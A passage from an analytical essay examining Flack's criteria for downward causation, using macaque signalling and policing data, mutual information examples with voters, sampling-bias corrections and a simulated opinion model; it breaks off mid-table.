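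The theory still needs much more testing. The 2021 paper compares its simulated forest with records from Barro Colorado Island for 1985 to 2015. In both, the number of species falls steadily, while the number of trees falls and then partly recovers. Harte and colleagues call this encouraging but don't attempt a detailed comparison. In the Santa Fe Institute's *Hybrid theory offers new way to model disturbed complex systems* (2024), Harte says that the general theory "may not be right" and suggests trying it on gas in a combustion tank. *Cross-Scale Modeling of Healthcare Norms and Patient Features Dynamics* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the theory to the records of tuberculosis patients, with treatment norms as the macroscopic variables. It uses simulations to study how norms and patients' characteristics might affect each other, so it extends the theory more than it tests it.

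For Flack's purposes, the main limitation of f(x, X) is that it doesn't distinguish tuning from simple feedback. Trees don't estimate the metabolism of their forest, so the forest example doesn't involve tuning. The Santa Fe Institute also gives the example of an epidemic, which does involve tuning because people notice that cases are rising and change their behaviour. The same kind of function could describe both examples.

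The function also uses the actual value of X rather than each component's estimate of it. If we read it as a model of tuning, it assumes that every component's estimate is correct, and so that all the estimates agree. It therefore can't show how a group gets from apparent to effective downward causation. To study that, one could replace X with each component's own estimate and let the estimates differ.

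Harte's work helps to explain why slowness matters. In a disturbed forest, the totals affect the trees even while changing fast, so an aggregate can influence its parts even when it changes quickly. But it must change slowly for the parts to learn its value and rely on it.

### Proteins, RNA and neural networks

Flack finds slow variables in many other systems. Proteins last longer than the RNA transcripts that encode them, and cells last longer than their proteins. In each case, Flack treats the slower thing as a kind of average of the faster activity below it. She adds that slow variables reduce uncertainty only if the system or its components can detect them. A cell that adjusts its production of a protein according to how much is already present might meet this condition, but a protein's long life alone is not enough.

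RNA shows how a slow variable can leave its parts freer to change. Many different sequences fold into the same structure, so over evolutionary time the structure changes more slowly than the sequence. As Flack explains, mutations can therefore change the sequence in many ways while selection keeps the structure the same. No RNA molecule estimates its own structure, so if this is tuning at all, it happens through selection over many generations.

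Flack's 2017 paper also discusses deep neural networks, which process data through many layers of simple units. It draws on experiments from that year by Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby, which suggested that training has two phases. In a fast "fitting" phase, the network learns to label its training data. In a slow "compression" phase, it discards details of the input that it doesn't need, which was thought to help it label new data correctly. Flack saw a parallel with the macaques, who first gather information by fighting and then combine it through signals, though she notes that their first phase is the slow one.

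The compression claim has not held up well as a general account of learning. In 2018 Andrew Saxe and co-workers found that compression appeared in networks whose units level off at extreme inputs, but generally not in networks with the widely used rectified linear units, which don't level off at high inputs. Networks without a compression phase could still do well on new data. Also, if the units involve no randomness, the estimated information depends on how finely researchers divide the units' activity into bins, so an apparent loss of information may only mean that the activity has become more clustered.

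Even if all networks did compress their inputs, that wouldn't show that their units tune to an aggregate. Flack suggests that the output of one layer influences the layer below through downward causation. But in a trained feedforward network, activity passes only from input to output, so the lower layers receive nothing from the higher ones. The output does affect lower layers during training, when the algorithm computes the whole network's error and adjusts every weight to reduce it. But the algorithm does this from outside the network, and no unit or weight makes its own estimate of the error.

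Layer normalisation, a common technique in neural networks, rescales each unit's activity using the average and spread of its whole layer, so an aggregate affects the individual units while the network is running. But the network computes that aggregate afresh for each input, so the aggregate changes no more slowly than the units do. Recurrent networks, which feed activity back to earlier units, could in principle maintain a slower summary of their own activity. This would count as tuning only if the units used that summary to adjust what they do.

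## How was time-scale separation measured in a group of macaques?

Flack's evidence that signals change more slowly than fights comes from one captive group of pigtailed macaques at a primate centre in Lawrenceville, Georgia. The group had 84 animals, of which 48 were socially mature: four adult males, 25 adult females and 19 subadults. Flack watched the group for 156 hours between June and October 1998, in an outdoor compound where she could see every animal. She followed each fight from start to finish, noting who attacked, who withdrew and who joined in, and recorded subordination signals whenever they occurred.

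### From fights to signals

A fight in these records is any interaction in which one animal threatens or attacks another. An animal wins if its opponent withdraws, for example by crouching, screaming or running away. The fight is a draw if both are aggressive and neither withdraws, or if the target does not respond. Size and experience affect who wins on average, but tiredness, a nearby ally or a recent defeat can change the outcome of a single fight. During the study, 761 pairs of mature animals fought at least once.

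The subordination signal is the silent bared-teeth display, in which a monkey draws back its lips and partly shows its teeth. Monkeys also make this face during fights, where it means only that they are about to give way. Flack therefore counted a display as a subordination signal only if the setting was peaceful and the sender was looking at the receiver and not crouching or fleeing. She recorded 1,218 of these signals, and 704 pairs exchanged at least one. Pairs that used the peaceful signal groomed each other more, made up more often after fights and fought less than pairs that showed their teeth only during fights.

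### From signals to power

Flack, de Waal and Krakauer (2005), in *Social Structure, Robustness, and Policing Cost in a Cognitively Sophisticated Species*, computed an animal's power as

P = T × H, with H = −Σ r log r.

Here T is the number of signals the animal receives, r is the share from each sender, and the sum runs over all senders. H is the entropy of the shares, so it is high when many senders contribute equally.

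Suppose three monkeys receive ten signals each. The first gets all ten from one sender, so its entropy H is 0 and its power is 0. The second gets two from each of five senders, which gives an entropy of 2.32 bits and a power of 23.2. The third also has five senders, but one of them sends six signals and the others send one each, so its power is 17.7. A simpler index, which Flack used in 2012, multiplies the number of signals T by the number of senders. The three monkeys score 10, 50 and 50 on this index, so it doesn't distinguish the second from the third.

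Power in the group was very unequal. It ranged from 0 to 1,101 on the entropy index, with a mean of 81, so the alpha male had more than a quarter of the total. In *The Immuno-Dynamics of Conflict Intervention in Social Systems*, Krakauer, Page and Flack (2011) report that three of the adult males had about 24, 9 and 8 times the average power of the other 45 animals.

Brush, Krakauer and Flack (2013), in *A Family of Algorithms for Computing Consensus about Node State*, compared seven ways of scoring the animals from the same signals. They checked each score against three measures from the fight records, which were how often fighters asked an animal for support, how much aggression it met when it intervened, and how much aggression it used. The simpler index accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in the three measures taken together, and the entropy index for 91 per cent. Eigenvector centrality,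 which gives more weight to signals from animals that themselves receive many, accounted for 90 per cent. The number of senders alone accounted for only 45 per cent.

Three different calculations therefore do about equally well, and we cannot tell from the data which of them, if any, resembles what the monkeys do. The indices differ more in how easily one animal could distort them. When Brush and colleagues reassigned all of an animal's signals to a single sender, its rank fell sharply on the entropy index but hardly changed on eigenvector centrality.

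The percentages make these results look like stronger evidence for Flack's prediction criterion than they are. The signals and the fights come from the same four months, so the scores match behaviour in that period rather than forecasting later behaviour. The match also depends on a few animals. Among the 12 with above-average power, Flack and colleagues found that power accounted for 93 per cent of the variation in how much aggression an animal met when it tried to break up fights, and 96 per cent of the variation in how well it succeeded. Among the 33 below the average, the figures were 2 and 12 per cent. The alpha male also strongly influenced the results for the powerful animals.

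The correlations also do not show that a powerful monkey estimates its power. A male that nobody attacks when he steps into a fight could learn from that experience alone that intervening is safe.

### Comparing the rates

To compare time scales, Flack counted how often the outcome of each pair's fights changed from one fight to the next, for example from a win to a loss or a draw. She did the same for the direction of each pair's signals.

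| | Fights | Peaceful signals |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 761 | 704 |
| Changes | 292 | 2 |
| Changes per pair | 0.384 | 0.003 |
| Most changes in one pair | 11 | 1 |
| Directional consistency | 90.16% | 99.7% |

The last row shows how one-sided the pairs were. Its signal figure comes originally from Flack and de Waal (2007), *Context modulates signal meaning in primate communication*. For fights, the score is the sum of the differences between wins and losses in each pair, divided by the total number of encounters. A pair in which one animal wins nine fights out of ten scores 80 per cent. Leaving draws aside, a score of 90.16 per cent means that the usual winner won about 95 per cent of the fights. A score of 99.7 per cent means that only one or two signals in a thousand went the other way. Both figures somewhat overstate how one-sided the pairs were, because a pair that met only once automatically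 scores 100 per cent.

Flack reports that signals change direction about 165 times more slowly than fights change outcome, but the raw counts give a ratio of about 135. The difference seems to come from rounding. She gives the rate for fights as 0.003 changes per pair per hour, whereas 292 changes in 761 pairs over 156 hours is a rate of about 0.0025. Dividing the rounded 0.003 by the unrounded rate for signals gives 165.

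The ratio is very uncertain because it depends on just two reversals. If reversals are independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for a count of two is about 0.24 to 7.2, which gives a ratio between about 37 and 1,100.

### Are signals really slower?

Both rates are per pair, but pairs fought more often than they signalled. A pair must signal at least twice to show a reversal, and pairs averaged only 1.7 signals. The 1,218 signals gave at most 514 chances to observe a reversal (1,218 minus the first signal in each of 704 pairs), and two of these, or 0.4 per cent, were reversals. The 2,409 recorded pairwise fights gave about 1,650 chances to observe a change of outcome, and 292 of these, or 18 per cent, were changes. By this measure, the outcome of fights changed about 45 times as often as the direction of signals. This estimate is rough because the pair counts exclude juveniles, but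 the fight total includes some of their fights and the signal total may include some of their signals.

The definitions also widen the gap between the two time scales. A fight has three possible outcomes, so a win followed by a draw counts as a change, but a signal has only two possible directions.

Even a fair count of changes would not distinguish a slow variable from one that is only less noisy. Suppose one monkey always has a 90 per cent chance of beating another. Two fights in a row will then have different outcomes 18 per cent of the time, which is about the rate in the macaque records, even though the relationship is not changing. The fights could therefore be noisy readings of relationships that are as stable as the signals. In that case the signals, like the bakers' ten-shop average, would be a less noisy measure rather than a slower variable.

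One could distinguish constant odds from shifting odds by checking how well one fight predicts another as the time between them grows. If the odds in a pair are constant, today's fight predicts a fight next month as well as it predicts one tomorrow. If the odds are shifting, the prediction gets worse as the gap grows, and the rate of this decline gives the time scale of the relationship. The macaque records have only about three fights per pair, too few to do this for each pair separately, though it might work for all the pairs together.

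For a monkey deciding whether to challenge a neighbour, a signal with little noise may be as useful as one that changes slowly. Flack concludes that a single signal predicts fights better than any single fight does. This is likely, but she infers it from the consistency figures, and signals could all agree and still be wrong about who would win. A direct test would compare how often the latest signal and the latest fight correctly predict the next fight.

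The low rate of reversals also comes from a period that counts as stable partly because reversals were rare. Flack describes the group as stable throughout, meaning that no reversal of signals changed any animal's power score. At two reversals among 704 pairs in four months, the average pair would reverse once in 117 years, several times the lifespan of a macaque. Reversals are probably concentrated in unsettled periods, such as when young animals grow up or a leader weakens, and this study does not include one.

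### The missing rate for power

Flack's comparison covers signals, but the aggregate property in her account of the whole group is the distribution of power. The 2017 paper states that signals and the distribution of power are both much slower than fights. In 2012, however, Flack wrote that there were too few data to estimate how fast the distribution of power changes.

The group produced about 61 signals a week during the observations, or between one and two per mature animal, so weekly power scores would mostly reflect chance. The published scores avoid this by using all four months of data, but that gives each animal a single score, which cannot show change over time. Overlapping windows of a month or more would give a series of scores, but neighbouring scores would share most of their signals and so would change slowly whatever the monkeys did.

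Flack expects power to change more slowly than signals because one relationship barely affects an animal's score. This reasoning holds best for powerful animals. On the simpler index, a monkey that receives 100 signals from 25 senders has a score of 2,500. If it loses a sender that gave four of those signals, its score falls by 8 per cent. A monkey that receives two signals from each of two senders loses 75 per cent of its score if one of them stops. Most animals in the group had little power, so many scores could be volatile.

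### Removing the policers

If power affects how the group behaves, one likely way is through policing, in which an animal intervenes in a fight without taking sides. It may step between the fighters, threaten both or simply approach. Flack and colleagues recorded 447 such interventions by mature animals, of which 189 stopped or calmed the fight. Three adult males and the alpha female made about 138 of the successful interventions.

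Flack, Krakauer and de Waal (2005), in *Robustness mechanisms in primate societies*, tested what policing does by temporarily removing the three males from the group, much as geneticists disable ("knock out") a gene to learn its function. On a randomly chosen day every two weeks, they kept the males indoors for ten hours, where the males could see and hear the others but could not intervene. Observation began after two hours, to let the group settle, and totaled 78 hours. The researchers compared each of the other 45 mature animals during these hours with the same animal during the 156 hours when the males were present. They left the alpha female in place because removing her might have upset the ranking among the females.

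Without the males, opponents had friendly contact after 17 per cent of fights instead of 25 per cent. This was the largest effect, with a partial η² of 0.41, meaning the removal accounted for about 41 per cent of the variation left after allowing for stable differences between animals. Aggression by animals intervening in others' fights rose in rate from 0.08 to 0.13 and in average intensity from 3.13 to 3.57, each with a partial η² of 0.27. Biting became more common, grooming fell slightly, and no other animals took over the policing.

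The rate of fights hardly changed. Flack and colleagues recorded 1,111 fights in the 156 hours with the males (7.1 an hour) and 570 in the 78 hours without them (7.3 an hour). The number of fighting pairs rose more, from 15.4 to 17.0 an hour, because each fight drew in more animals. Flack and colleagues conclude that policing also prevents fights from starting, but these totals are weaker evidence for that than for its effect on how far fights spread. The totals may understate the change among the other animals, since the males' own fights could be counted only while they were present.

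Competition for the absent males' places does not seem to explain the increase in fighting. If animals had been competing for those places, they should have retaliated more and challenged their superiors more often. Retaliation did not increase, and low-ranking animals attacked higher-ranking ones less than before. The researchers also found no similar disruption when a low-ranking female left the group because of illness. This is a weak control, because it compares one sick female, who left permanently near the end of the study, with three powerful males who came and went on random days.

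Flack, Girvan and colleagues (2006) analysed the experiment again in *Policing stabilizes construction of social niches in primates*, looking at who groomed, played and sat with whom. Taking three well-connected animals out of a network changes it even if the others behave as before, so the researchers deleted the males from the records of ordinary days and compared that network with the one from days when the males were really absent. When the males were really absent, the remaining animals had fewer grooming partners (P = 0.009) and play partners (P = 0.027), but the number of animals they sat in contact with did not change significantly. They also tended more to groom and play with animals that had about as many partners as they did, and the animals near a given monkey were more often near one another.

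### Is power the cause?

The experiment is good evidence that the three males affected how the others behaved. Flack and colleagues go further and call the group's social organisation "not an epiphenomenon but a causal structure". They reason that unequal power reduces the burden of policing enough for a few animals to do it, and that policing then changes everyone's relationships. The experiment tests only the second step, and the evidence for the first is the correlation between power and the burden of policing.

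Removing the males also changed several things at once. The group lost their interventions, but also three of its four adult males, who had some of the highest power scores. The researchers suggest that the mere presence of policers may restrain the others, since fewer than a fifth of fights received a successful intervention. The remaining monkeys presumably still knew who was powerful, because they could see and hear the males and the removals were short. If so, the experiment stopped the males from acting on their power without changing the group's estimates of it.

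A model by Krakauer and colleagues shows that policing can work even if no animal estimates another's power. In it, aggression spreads from animal to animal like an infection, and policers break up fights and return the fighters to a peaceful state. Above a threshold number of policers, fighting almost disappears. To isolate power as a cause, researchers would have to change what the monkeys believe about it while keeping the same animals in the compound. For example, they might play recordings that suggest a powerful male has lost a fight, and see whether monkeys that had no part in it behave differently towards him.

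All of these results come from one group. *Detecting Instability in Animal Social Networks*, a study of rhesus macaques, suggests that policing may stabilise only societies where power is as unequal as it was in that group.

### How the group does on the five criteria

With the distribution of power as the aggregate, the evidence for each of the criteria in Flack's introduction is as follows.

| Criterion | Status | Evidence |
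|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Partly measured | Power matches how animals fare in fights in the same months, mainly at the top |
| Robustness | Inferred | Scores combine many signals, but nobody disturbed the signals to see what happened |
| Near-universal use | Inferred for a few animals, untested for most | Powerful animals police more and meet less aggression |
| Agreement | Untested | No measurement of individual animals' estimates |
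| Rising mutual information | Untested | One power score per animal for the whole period |

The removals offer some indirect support for robustness. The three males were absent on about ten days during the study, yet only two pairs reversed their signals in observations on ordinary days. But the removals took whole animals away for short periods, whereas Flack's criterion for the macaques concerns small disturbances in signalling.

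On the question of use, DeDeo, Krakauer and Flack (2010), in *Inductive Game Theory and the Dynamics of Animal Conflict*, found that monkeys' decisions to fight depended on memory and on their relation to two other animals at once. So the monkeys consider more than their one-to-one relationships, but this is far from an estimate of power across the whole group.

The power index measures how widely an animal's group-mates signal to it. Although Flack defines power as a degree of consensus, the index does not show whether the group-mates would rank the whole group in the same order. Brush and colleagues note that the consensus ranking might not match the ranking that any single monkey would give. Flack expects agreement on the ranking to be more likely when every pair has fought, but at least 367 of the 1,128 possible pairs of mature animals did not fight during the observations. Comparing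 how different monkeys distribute their signals among the same receivers could begin to test agreement, although the comparison would be rough with an average of 25 signals per sender.

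## What does rising mutual information between levels show?

Of the five criteria for effective downward causation, only the one about mutual information has a formula. It is I(S;M|E), the information that the aggregate S and the behaviour M share given the environment E. Flack interprets an increase over time as a sign that the group is overcoming the "inherent subjectivity" of noisy components that see only part of the world. The macaque records can't show an increase, but a much smaller group can illustrate what an increase could mean.

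### Three voters

Suppose three people each vote yes or no by tossing a fair coin, and S is the majority vote. Each voter is on the winning side unless both of the others vote against her, so she agrees with the majority three times in four. Knowing her vote reduces the uncertainty about S from 1 bit to 0.81 bits, so the mutual information between her vote and S is 0.19 bits.

Now suppose the three always reach a consensus before they vote, and a yes is as likely as a no. Across many such groups, any one vote reveals the majority, so the shared information is 1 bit. Flack's criterion describes this kind of rise.

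But a researcher who follows a single group after it has settled on yes will find 0 bits of mutual information. Every vote and every majority is yes, so there is no uncertainty about either to reduce. A group in complete agreement can therefore fail the test because its votes don't vary.

Similarly, in the Ising model, which physicists use to study a grid of tiny magnets that tend to align with their neighbours, mutual information peaks at the transition between disorder and order, as *Information Flow in Finite Flocks* (2018) notes. In *Mutual Information as a Tool for Identifying Phase Transitions*, Wicks, Chapman and Dendy found a similar peak in a simulated flock of 3,000 particles. Each particle took the average heading of its neighbours, plus some random noise. The mutual information between the particles' positions and headings was highest near the transition and fell towards zero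 when there was a lot of noise. It also fell, within the margin of error, when there was very little noise and the particles all moved together. These studies show that mutual information need not keep rising as a system becomes more orderly, although they don't compare a component with an aggregate.

### Common causes

Suppose instead that the voters never talk but all follow the same newspaper, which recommends yes half the time and no half the time. One vote again reveals the majority, so I(S;Mᵢ), where Mᵢ is a single voter's vote, is 1 bit. To control for the newspaper, we can calculate the mutual information separately for the days it recommended yes and the days it recommended no, then average the two. The votes don't vary within either set of days, so this average, I(S;Mᵢ|E), is 0.

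| Situation | One vote and S | One vote and S, given E | All votes and S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | 0.19 bits | 0.19 bits | 1 bit |
| Consensus, across many groups | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Consensus, within one group | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| All follow the newspaper | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

In the first three rows, the voters ignore the newspaper, so conditioning on it makes no difference.

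Conditioning works only if the researcher measures the environment accurately. If her record of the newspaper's recommendations is wrong at random one time in ten, she will get 0.47 bits for I(S;Mᵢ|E) instead of 0. If her records get worse over time, this value will rise even though the voters' behavior hasn't changed.

For the macaques, E is fighting ability, which Flack describes as not directly observable. Fight outcomes are an obvious substitute, but they may also depend on power, for example if a monkey gives way because it knows its opponent is powerful. Conditioning on something the group's own behaviour affects can create shared information, as it did for the two coins when someone knew whether they matched.

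Measuring the environment separately is safer. In a study of spider monkeys, Ramos-Fernandez and colleagues used the size and abundance of fruiting trees to calculate how much food was available, then compared this with subgroup sizes. A simulation avoids the problem altogether. In *Conflicts of interest improve collective computation of adaptive social structures* (2018), the researchers knew the simulated animals' "true" fighting abilities, so they could measure how much information the resulting power structure carried about those abilities. They found that conflicts of interest could make the power structure more accurate. But this comparison tests accuracy, not the link between the aggregate and the components' behaviour.

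### When the votes determine the aggregate

In Flack's formula, M stands for the behaviour of all the components. This causes a problem for the voters, because the three votes together determine the majority exactly. Once we know them all, no uncertainty about S remains, so

I(S;M) = H(S) − H(S|M) = H(S).

The mutual information then equals the entropy of the majority. It is 1 bit both when the voters toss coins and when they always agree, so it doesn't distinguish independence from consensus.

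Mutual information between the levels can also rise when the voters have no influence on one another. If each independently votes yes 90 per cent of the time, the majority is yes 97 per cent of the time, and H(S) is 0.18 bits. If opinion shifts until each voter is equally likely to vote yes or no, H(S) rises to 1 bit, although the voters are still independent.

Conditioning on the environment doesn't solve this, because I(S;M|E) then equals H(S|E), the uncertainty about the majority given the environment. Suppose E is the correct answer to a question, and each voter independently gets it right 90 per cent of the time. If one voter decides alone, H(S|E) is 0.47 bits. If all three vote, the majority is right 97 per cent of the time and H(S|E) falls to 0.18 bits. Flack suggests pooling estimates as one way for a group to overcome its members' subjectivity, but here pooling lowers her measure.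 If the voters chose their answers by tossing coins, it would rise to 1 bit.

H(S|E) is more useful for another of Flack's questions, which is how much of an aggregate comes from the environment and how much from the group. The entropy of S splits into the two parts:

H(S) = I(S;E) + H(S|E).

If H(S|E) is most of the total, then in Flack's terms the components are largely constructing the aggregate. She predicts that such aggregates scale superlinearly, which presumably means that they more than double when the system doubles in size. But random errors also add to H(S|E), so a high value doesn't show that the group has processed any information.

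### Measuring the link between levels

The simplest remedy is to compare the aggregate with one component at a time, as in the rise from 0.19 bits to 1 bit. Reporting every component's value, not just the average, also helps. If two of the three voters always vote alike and the third votes by coin toss, each of the pair shares 1 bit with the majority and the third shares none. The average of 0.67 bits could suggest that the whole group has become more coordinated, but it comes entirely from one pair. Single-component values can also miss cases where the aggregate depends on components only in combination. Researchers have developed measures of synergy for these cases.

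The 0.19 bits in the coin-tossing group arise because each vote counts towards the majority, not because the voters influence each other. Comparing each vote with the total of the other two removes this effect, giving 0 bits for coin tosses and still 1 bit for consensus. The correction matters less in a large group, since with 101 coin-tossing voters each vote shares less than 0.005 bits with the majority. It would still matter for an aggregate that depends heavily on a few components.

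Another remedy is to compare today's aggregate with tomorrow's behaviour, which can't have influenced it. This time lag works best when the component is also left out of the aggregate. If the three voters each choose by a single coin toss and never change their votes, today's majority shares 0.19 bits with each of tomorrow's votes, even though nobody has responded to anyone.

Time lags can also reveal influence that same-time comparisons miss. In a model of cells forming patterns, *Collective is different* (2025) compared the information two cells share at a single moment with the information shared between their entire histories. The single-moment figure peaked and then fell to about 0.23 bits at late times, only 15 per cent of the total. If the mutual information between an aggregate and its components followed a similar course, a researcher could find a rise or a fall depending on when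 she measured it.

Measuring change in a group that is settling down requires many runs that start from similar conditions. A researcher can then compare all the runs at the first step, then at the second, and so on. This is easy in a simulation, but a real group has only one history. Separate groups could serve as the runs, as could separate decisions by the same group, such as a committee's votes on 200 unrelated motions. The merits of each motion would then be part of E, since members might all vote for a good motion without any discussion.

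A long record of one group can sometimes reveal mutual information that a short one misses. *Information Flow in Finite Flocks with Topological Interactions* (2018) explains that the shared heading of a highly ordered flock can drift at random without any loss of order. Over a few seconds the heading barely changes, so a bird and its flock would seem to share little information. Over a longer period the flock turns in many directions and the bird turns with it, so the same relationship would give a much higher value. Comparisons between early and late periods should therefore use periods of equal length.

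### Agreement through copying

Even with all these remedies, a rise in mutual information doesn't show that any component is tuning to the aggregate. The clearest counterexample is the voter model, a standard model of how opinions spread. In this model, a random agent repeatedly adopts the opinion of a random neighbour, with no outside influences such as news media, and a finite population always reaches consensus eventually (Redner, 2017, *Dynamics of Voter Models on Simple and Complex Networks*). The process stops only when all the agents share one of the two opinions (*Timing interactions in social simulations*, 2013).

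Suppose the three voters start with coin tosses, and at each step a random voter copies one of the other two. If the group is split two to one, it has a one-in-three chance of reaching consensus at the next step. After t steps, a given voter disagrees with the majority with probability ¼(2/3)ᵗ. Across many runs, the shared information therefore grows as follows.

| Steps | One vote and the majority | One vote and the other two votes |
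|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.19 bits | 0 bits |
| 3 | 0.62 bits | 0.49 bits |
| 10 | 0.96 bits | 0.95 bits |

Conditioning on the environment doesn't change the mutual information, because the voters don't respond to the environment. Adding a time lag doesn't remove it either, because today's majority predicts tomorrow's votes, even though no voter ever looks at more than one other vote.

Copying a random neighbour's vote is different from using it to estimate the majority, even though Flack's apparent form allows very poor estimates, including one from a single vote. The baker who knew only two shops used their prices to estimate the town's average, so she would change her own price if she saw reliable figures for the whole town, whereas a voter who simply copies her neighbour would ignore a count of all the votes. The mutual information can be the same in both cases, so a rise is evidence of effective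 downward causation only if there is separate evidence of tuning.

The speed of the rise doesn't show whether agents are responding to the group or copying one another. In another standard model, the majority rule, groups of agents adopt the majority opinion in their neighbourhood, and *Sociophysics models inspired by the Ising model* (2025) notes that this can produce consensus faster than the voter model. If our three voters all used the majority rule, their shared information would rise to 1 bit in a single step. But voters who copy one another could reach almost the same level in the same time if they met often enough. The same question applies to the simulated opinions of Widler and colleagues, whose agents also meet in pairs.

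Kim, Valentini and colleagues (2021), in *Informational architecture across non-living and living collectives*, hope that information theory can distinguish collectives that behave alike but follow different rules. They recommend using several measures, including directional ones such as transfer entropy. For the voters, it would also help to know who met whom. If a voter's next vote depends only on the person she has just met, the state of the rest of the group won't improve a prediction based on that person. If it does, she may be responding to the wider group.

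### How small samples inflate the estimate

So far, the probabilities have been known, but researchers have to estimate them from data. The simplest method is to sort the aggregate into *a* states and the behaviour into *b* states, count how often each combination occurs in *N* observations, and put these frequencies into the formula for mutual information. This "plug-in" estimate is usually too high. Even if the two are unrelated, some combinations will occur more often than others by chance, and the calculation counts this unevenness as shared information.

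Panzeri and Treves (1996), in *Analytical estimates of limited sampling biases in different information measures*, studied this problem in recordings of neurons. For unrelated variables, the average excess is about

(a − 1)(b − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits,

a result that they trace to work by Miller in 1955. For yes-or-no votes and 100 observations, this is only 0.007 bits. With ten states each and 100 observations, it is about 0.58 bits from chance alone. The formula assumes that every combination occurs many times, whereas here there is only one observation per combination on average. If all the states are equally likely, an exact calculation gives an even larger bias of about 0.69 bits.

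Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions* that averaging the results for many components doesn't remove the bias. They also warn that the bias can make emergent effects look larger than they are, because estimates for several components together are more biased than estimates for single ones. Conditioning on the environment E increases the bias further because it divides the data. If E has five states, the bias is about five times as large, so keeping it at 0.58 bits would take 500 observations instead of 100.

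A constant bias would have little effect on Flack's test, which is about change. But the bias can change too, especially if the components interact less as the group settles down, as the macaques do. With ten states at each level, a drop from 400 observations a month to 200 would raise the bias from 0.15 to 0.29 bits, which could be mistaken for a new level of organisation forming. The simplest precaution is to use the same states and the same number of observations in every period. Lorenz and colleagues found that the bias shrinks as the true information grows, so the remaining error should make a real rise look slightly too small.

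The choice of states also matters. Wicks and colleagues note that bins that are too wide hide real structure, while bins that are too narrow make even a random flock seem to contain information. *Confirmation bias through selective readout of information encoded in human parietal cortex* is an example of good practice. Its main analyses used only three bins, with at least nine observations for each combination, and the researchers checked that five, seven and nine bins gave similar patterns.

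### Shuffling and better estimators

A shuffling test shows how much mutual information would appear by chance. The researcher randomly re-pairs the values of the two variables, which breaks any link between them, and recalculates the mutual information. *Bursting Neurons in the Hippocampal Formation Encode Features of LFP Rhythms* did this 100 times for each neuron and counted a result as significant only if the real value was higher than every shuffled one. Ramos-Fernandez and colleagues similarly used 1,000 permutations to test whether one spider monkey's presence predicted another's. A test of I(S;Mᵢ|E) should shuffle only among observations with the same environment, so that each variable keeps its own link to E.

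Some researchers also subtract the average shuffled value from the real one to correct for bias. This can go wrong when the variables are closely linked, because shuffling creates combinations that never occur in reality. Suppose a component always matches the aggregate, with ten equally likely states and 100 observations. The more general formula of Panzeri and Treves gives a bias of about −0.06 bits, but shuffling gives a correction of roughly 0.6 bits, and subtracting that would make the link look weaker than it is. The problem gets worse as a group approaches consensus, so the correction could hide part of the rise that Flack's test is meant to detect. Shuffling is therefore better for testing whether there is any link than for measuring how strong it is.

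Ince, Schultz and Panzeri (2015), in *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities*, describe several better corrections. The Panzeri–Treves method estimates which combinations can occur and subtracts the bias the formula predicts for them. Quadratic extrapolation repeats the calculation with halves and quarters of the data, and uses the trend to estimate what an unlimited sample would give. The Nemenman–Shafee–Bialek method is Bayesian and harder to compute. It was especially effective in simulations of eight neurons, but *An information theoretic method to resolve millisecond-scale spike timing precision* notes that it is still biased and that its estimates can keep rising with more bins.

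These methods can greatly reduce the data needed. In one simulation in *A toolbox for the fast information analysis*, the plug-in estimate needed about 100 trials per stimulus for each possible response, whereas two corrected estimates needed about three. In *Correcting for the sampling bias problem in spike train information measures*, Panzeri, Senatore and colleagues (2007) recommend combining a more elaborate shuffling procedure with another correction, and report that one trial per possible response can then be enough. If the same ratios held for an aggregate and a behaviour with ten states each, the plug-in estimate would need about 10,000 observations and the combined method about 100.

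Those figures assume independent observations, which a slow aggregate often doesn't provide. The bakers' 30-day average has only ten non-overlapping values in 300 days, however many prices go into it. Two unrelated variables that both drift slowly can also seem closely linked in a short record. Ordinary shuffling doesn't reveal this, because it breaks up the drift as well as any link. A better test keeps each series in order and pairs the aggregate from one run with the behaviour from another. With only one group, a researcher can shift one series by several months against the other, but if the aggregate barely changes in that time, the record is probably too short to show whether the link is real.

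## Does a simulated population meet all five criteria?

In a simulation, researchers can record what every component does and repeat the run as often as they like, so they should be able to test all five criteria. Widler and colleagues built a model of political opinion and applied Flack's criteria to it. They conclude that downward causation arises in every version of the model and drives agents to consensus. But they computed much less than the criteria require, and some of what they attribute to downward causation could happen even if no agent changed its opinion.

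### How the agents form opinions

The model has 2,500 agents and up to ten issues, each with two to ten choices. Each agent gives every choice a strength, which starts at a random value between 0 and 3, and prefers the strongest choice on each issue. At each step, every agent picks another at random from the whole population, learns that agent's preferred choice on some issue, and increases its own strength for that choice.

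The agents also belong to groups, which stand for social identities. A statement from a group-mate adds as much as 20 to the strength of a choice. A statement from a member of another group adds 1, or nothing in runs where agents ignore other groups. At each step, an agent leaves its group with a fixed probability, set for the run at between 0 and 0.01. An agent without a group joins one with a probability of 0.1 per step.

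The updating rule comes from a 2008 model by André Martins, one of Widler's co-authors. Agents assume that others pick the best choice more often than not, so they take each statement in favour of a choice as evidence for it. By Bayes' rule, each statement multiplies the odds that the choice is best by a fixed factor, which adds a fixed amount to the logarithm of the odds. The strengths are therefore weighted counts of the statements an agent has heard. Agents treat every statement as fresh evidence, even though group-mates mostly repeat what they have heard from one another.

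As the counts grow, an agent needs more and more contrary statements before it changes its preferred choice. Widler and colleagues call this the activation barrier. In the run they analyse most closely, it rises from about 2 at the start to about 500 at step 50 and 10,000 at step 200.

The last figure fits the rules if group-mates go over the run's only issue 20 times when they meet, adding 20 each time, for a total of 400 per meeting. With eight groups, an agent hears from a group-mate about once every eight steps, or 25 times in 200 steps, and 25 × 400 is 10,000. In that case, an agent that has heard only one choice for 5,000 steps would have to hear only a different choice for about 5,000 more before it switched.

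### Three regimes

Widler and colleagues follow the population with two measures. The first is a diversity index for each group. If a share p of the group prefers each of k choices, the index is

−Σ p ln p / ln k.

It is 0 when the group is unanimous and 1 when it is evenly divided. With five choices, a group split 90 to 10 between two of them scores 0.20. The second measure compares two groups by the cosine similarity of their shares, p and q:

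Σ pq / √(Σp² Σq²).

This measure is 0 if the groups are unanimous for different choices and 1 if their shares are identical. A high value means that the groups resemble each other, even if their members disagree. The measure starts near 1 in every run, for example, because both groups are almost evenly divided at first.

The results depend mainly on how often agents leave their groups. The table gives approximate times for each regime.

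| Chance of leaving per step | Average stay | Within groups | Across groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, ignoring other groups | Permanent | Agreement by step 500 | No convergence |
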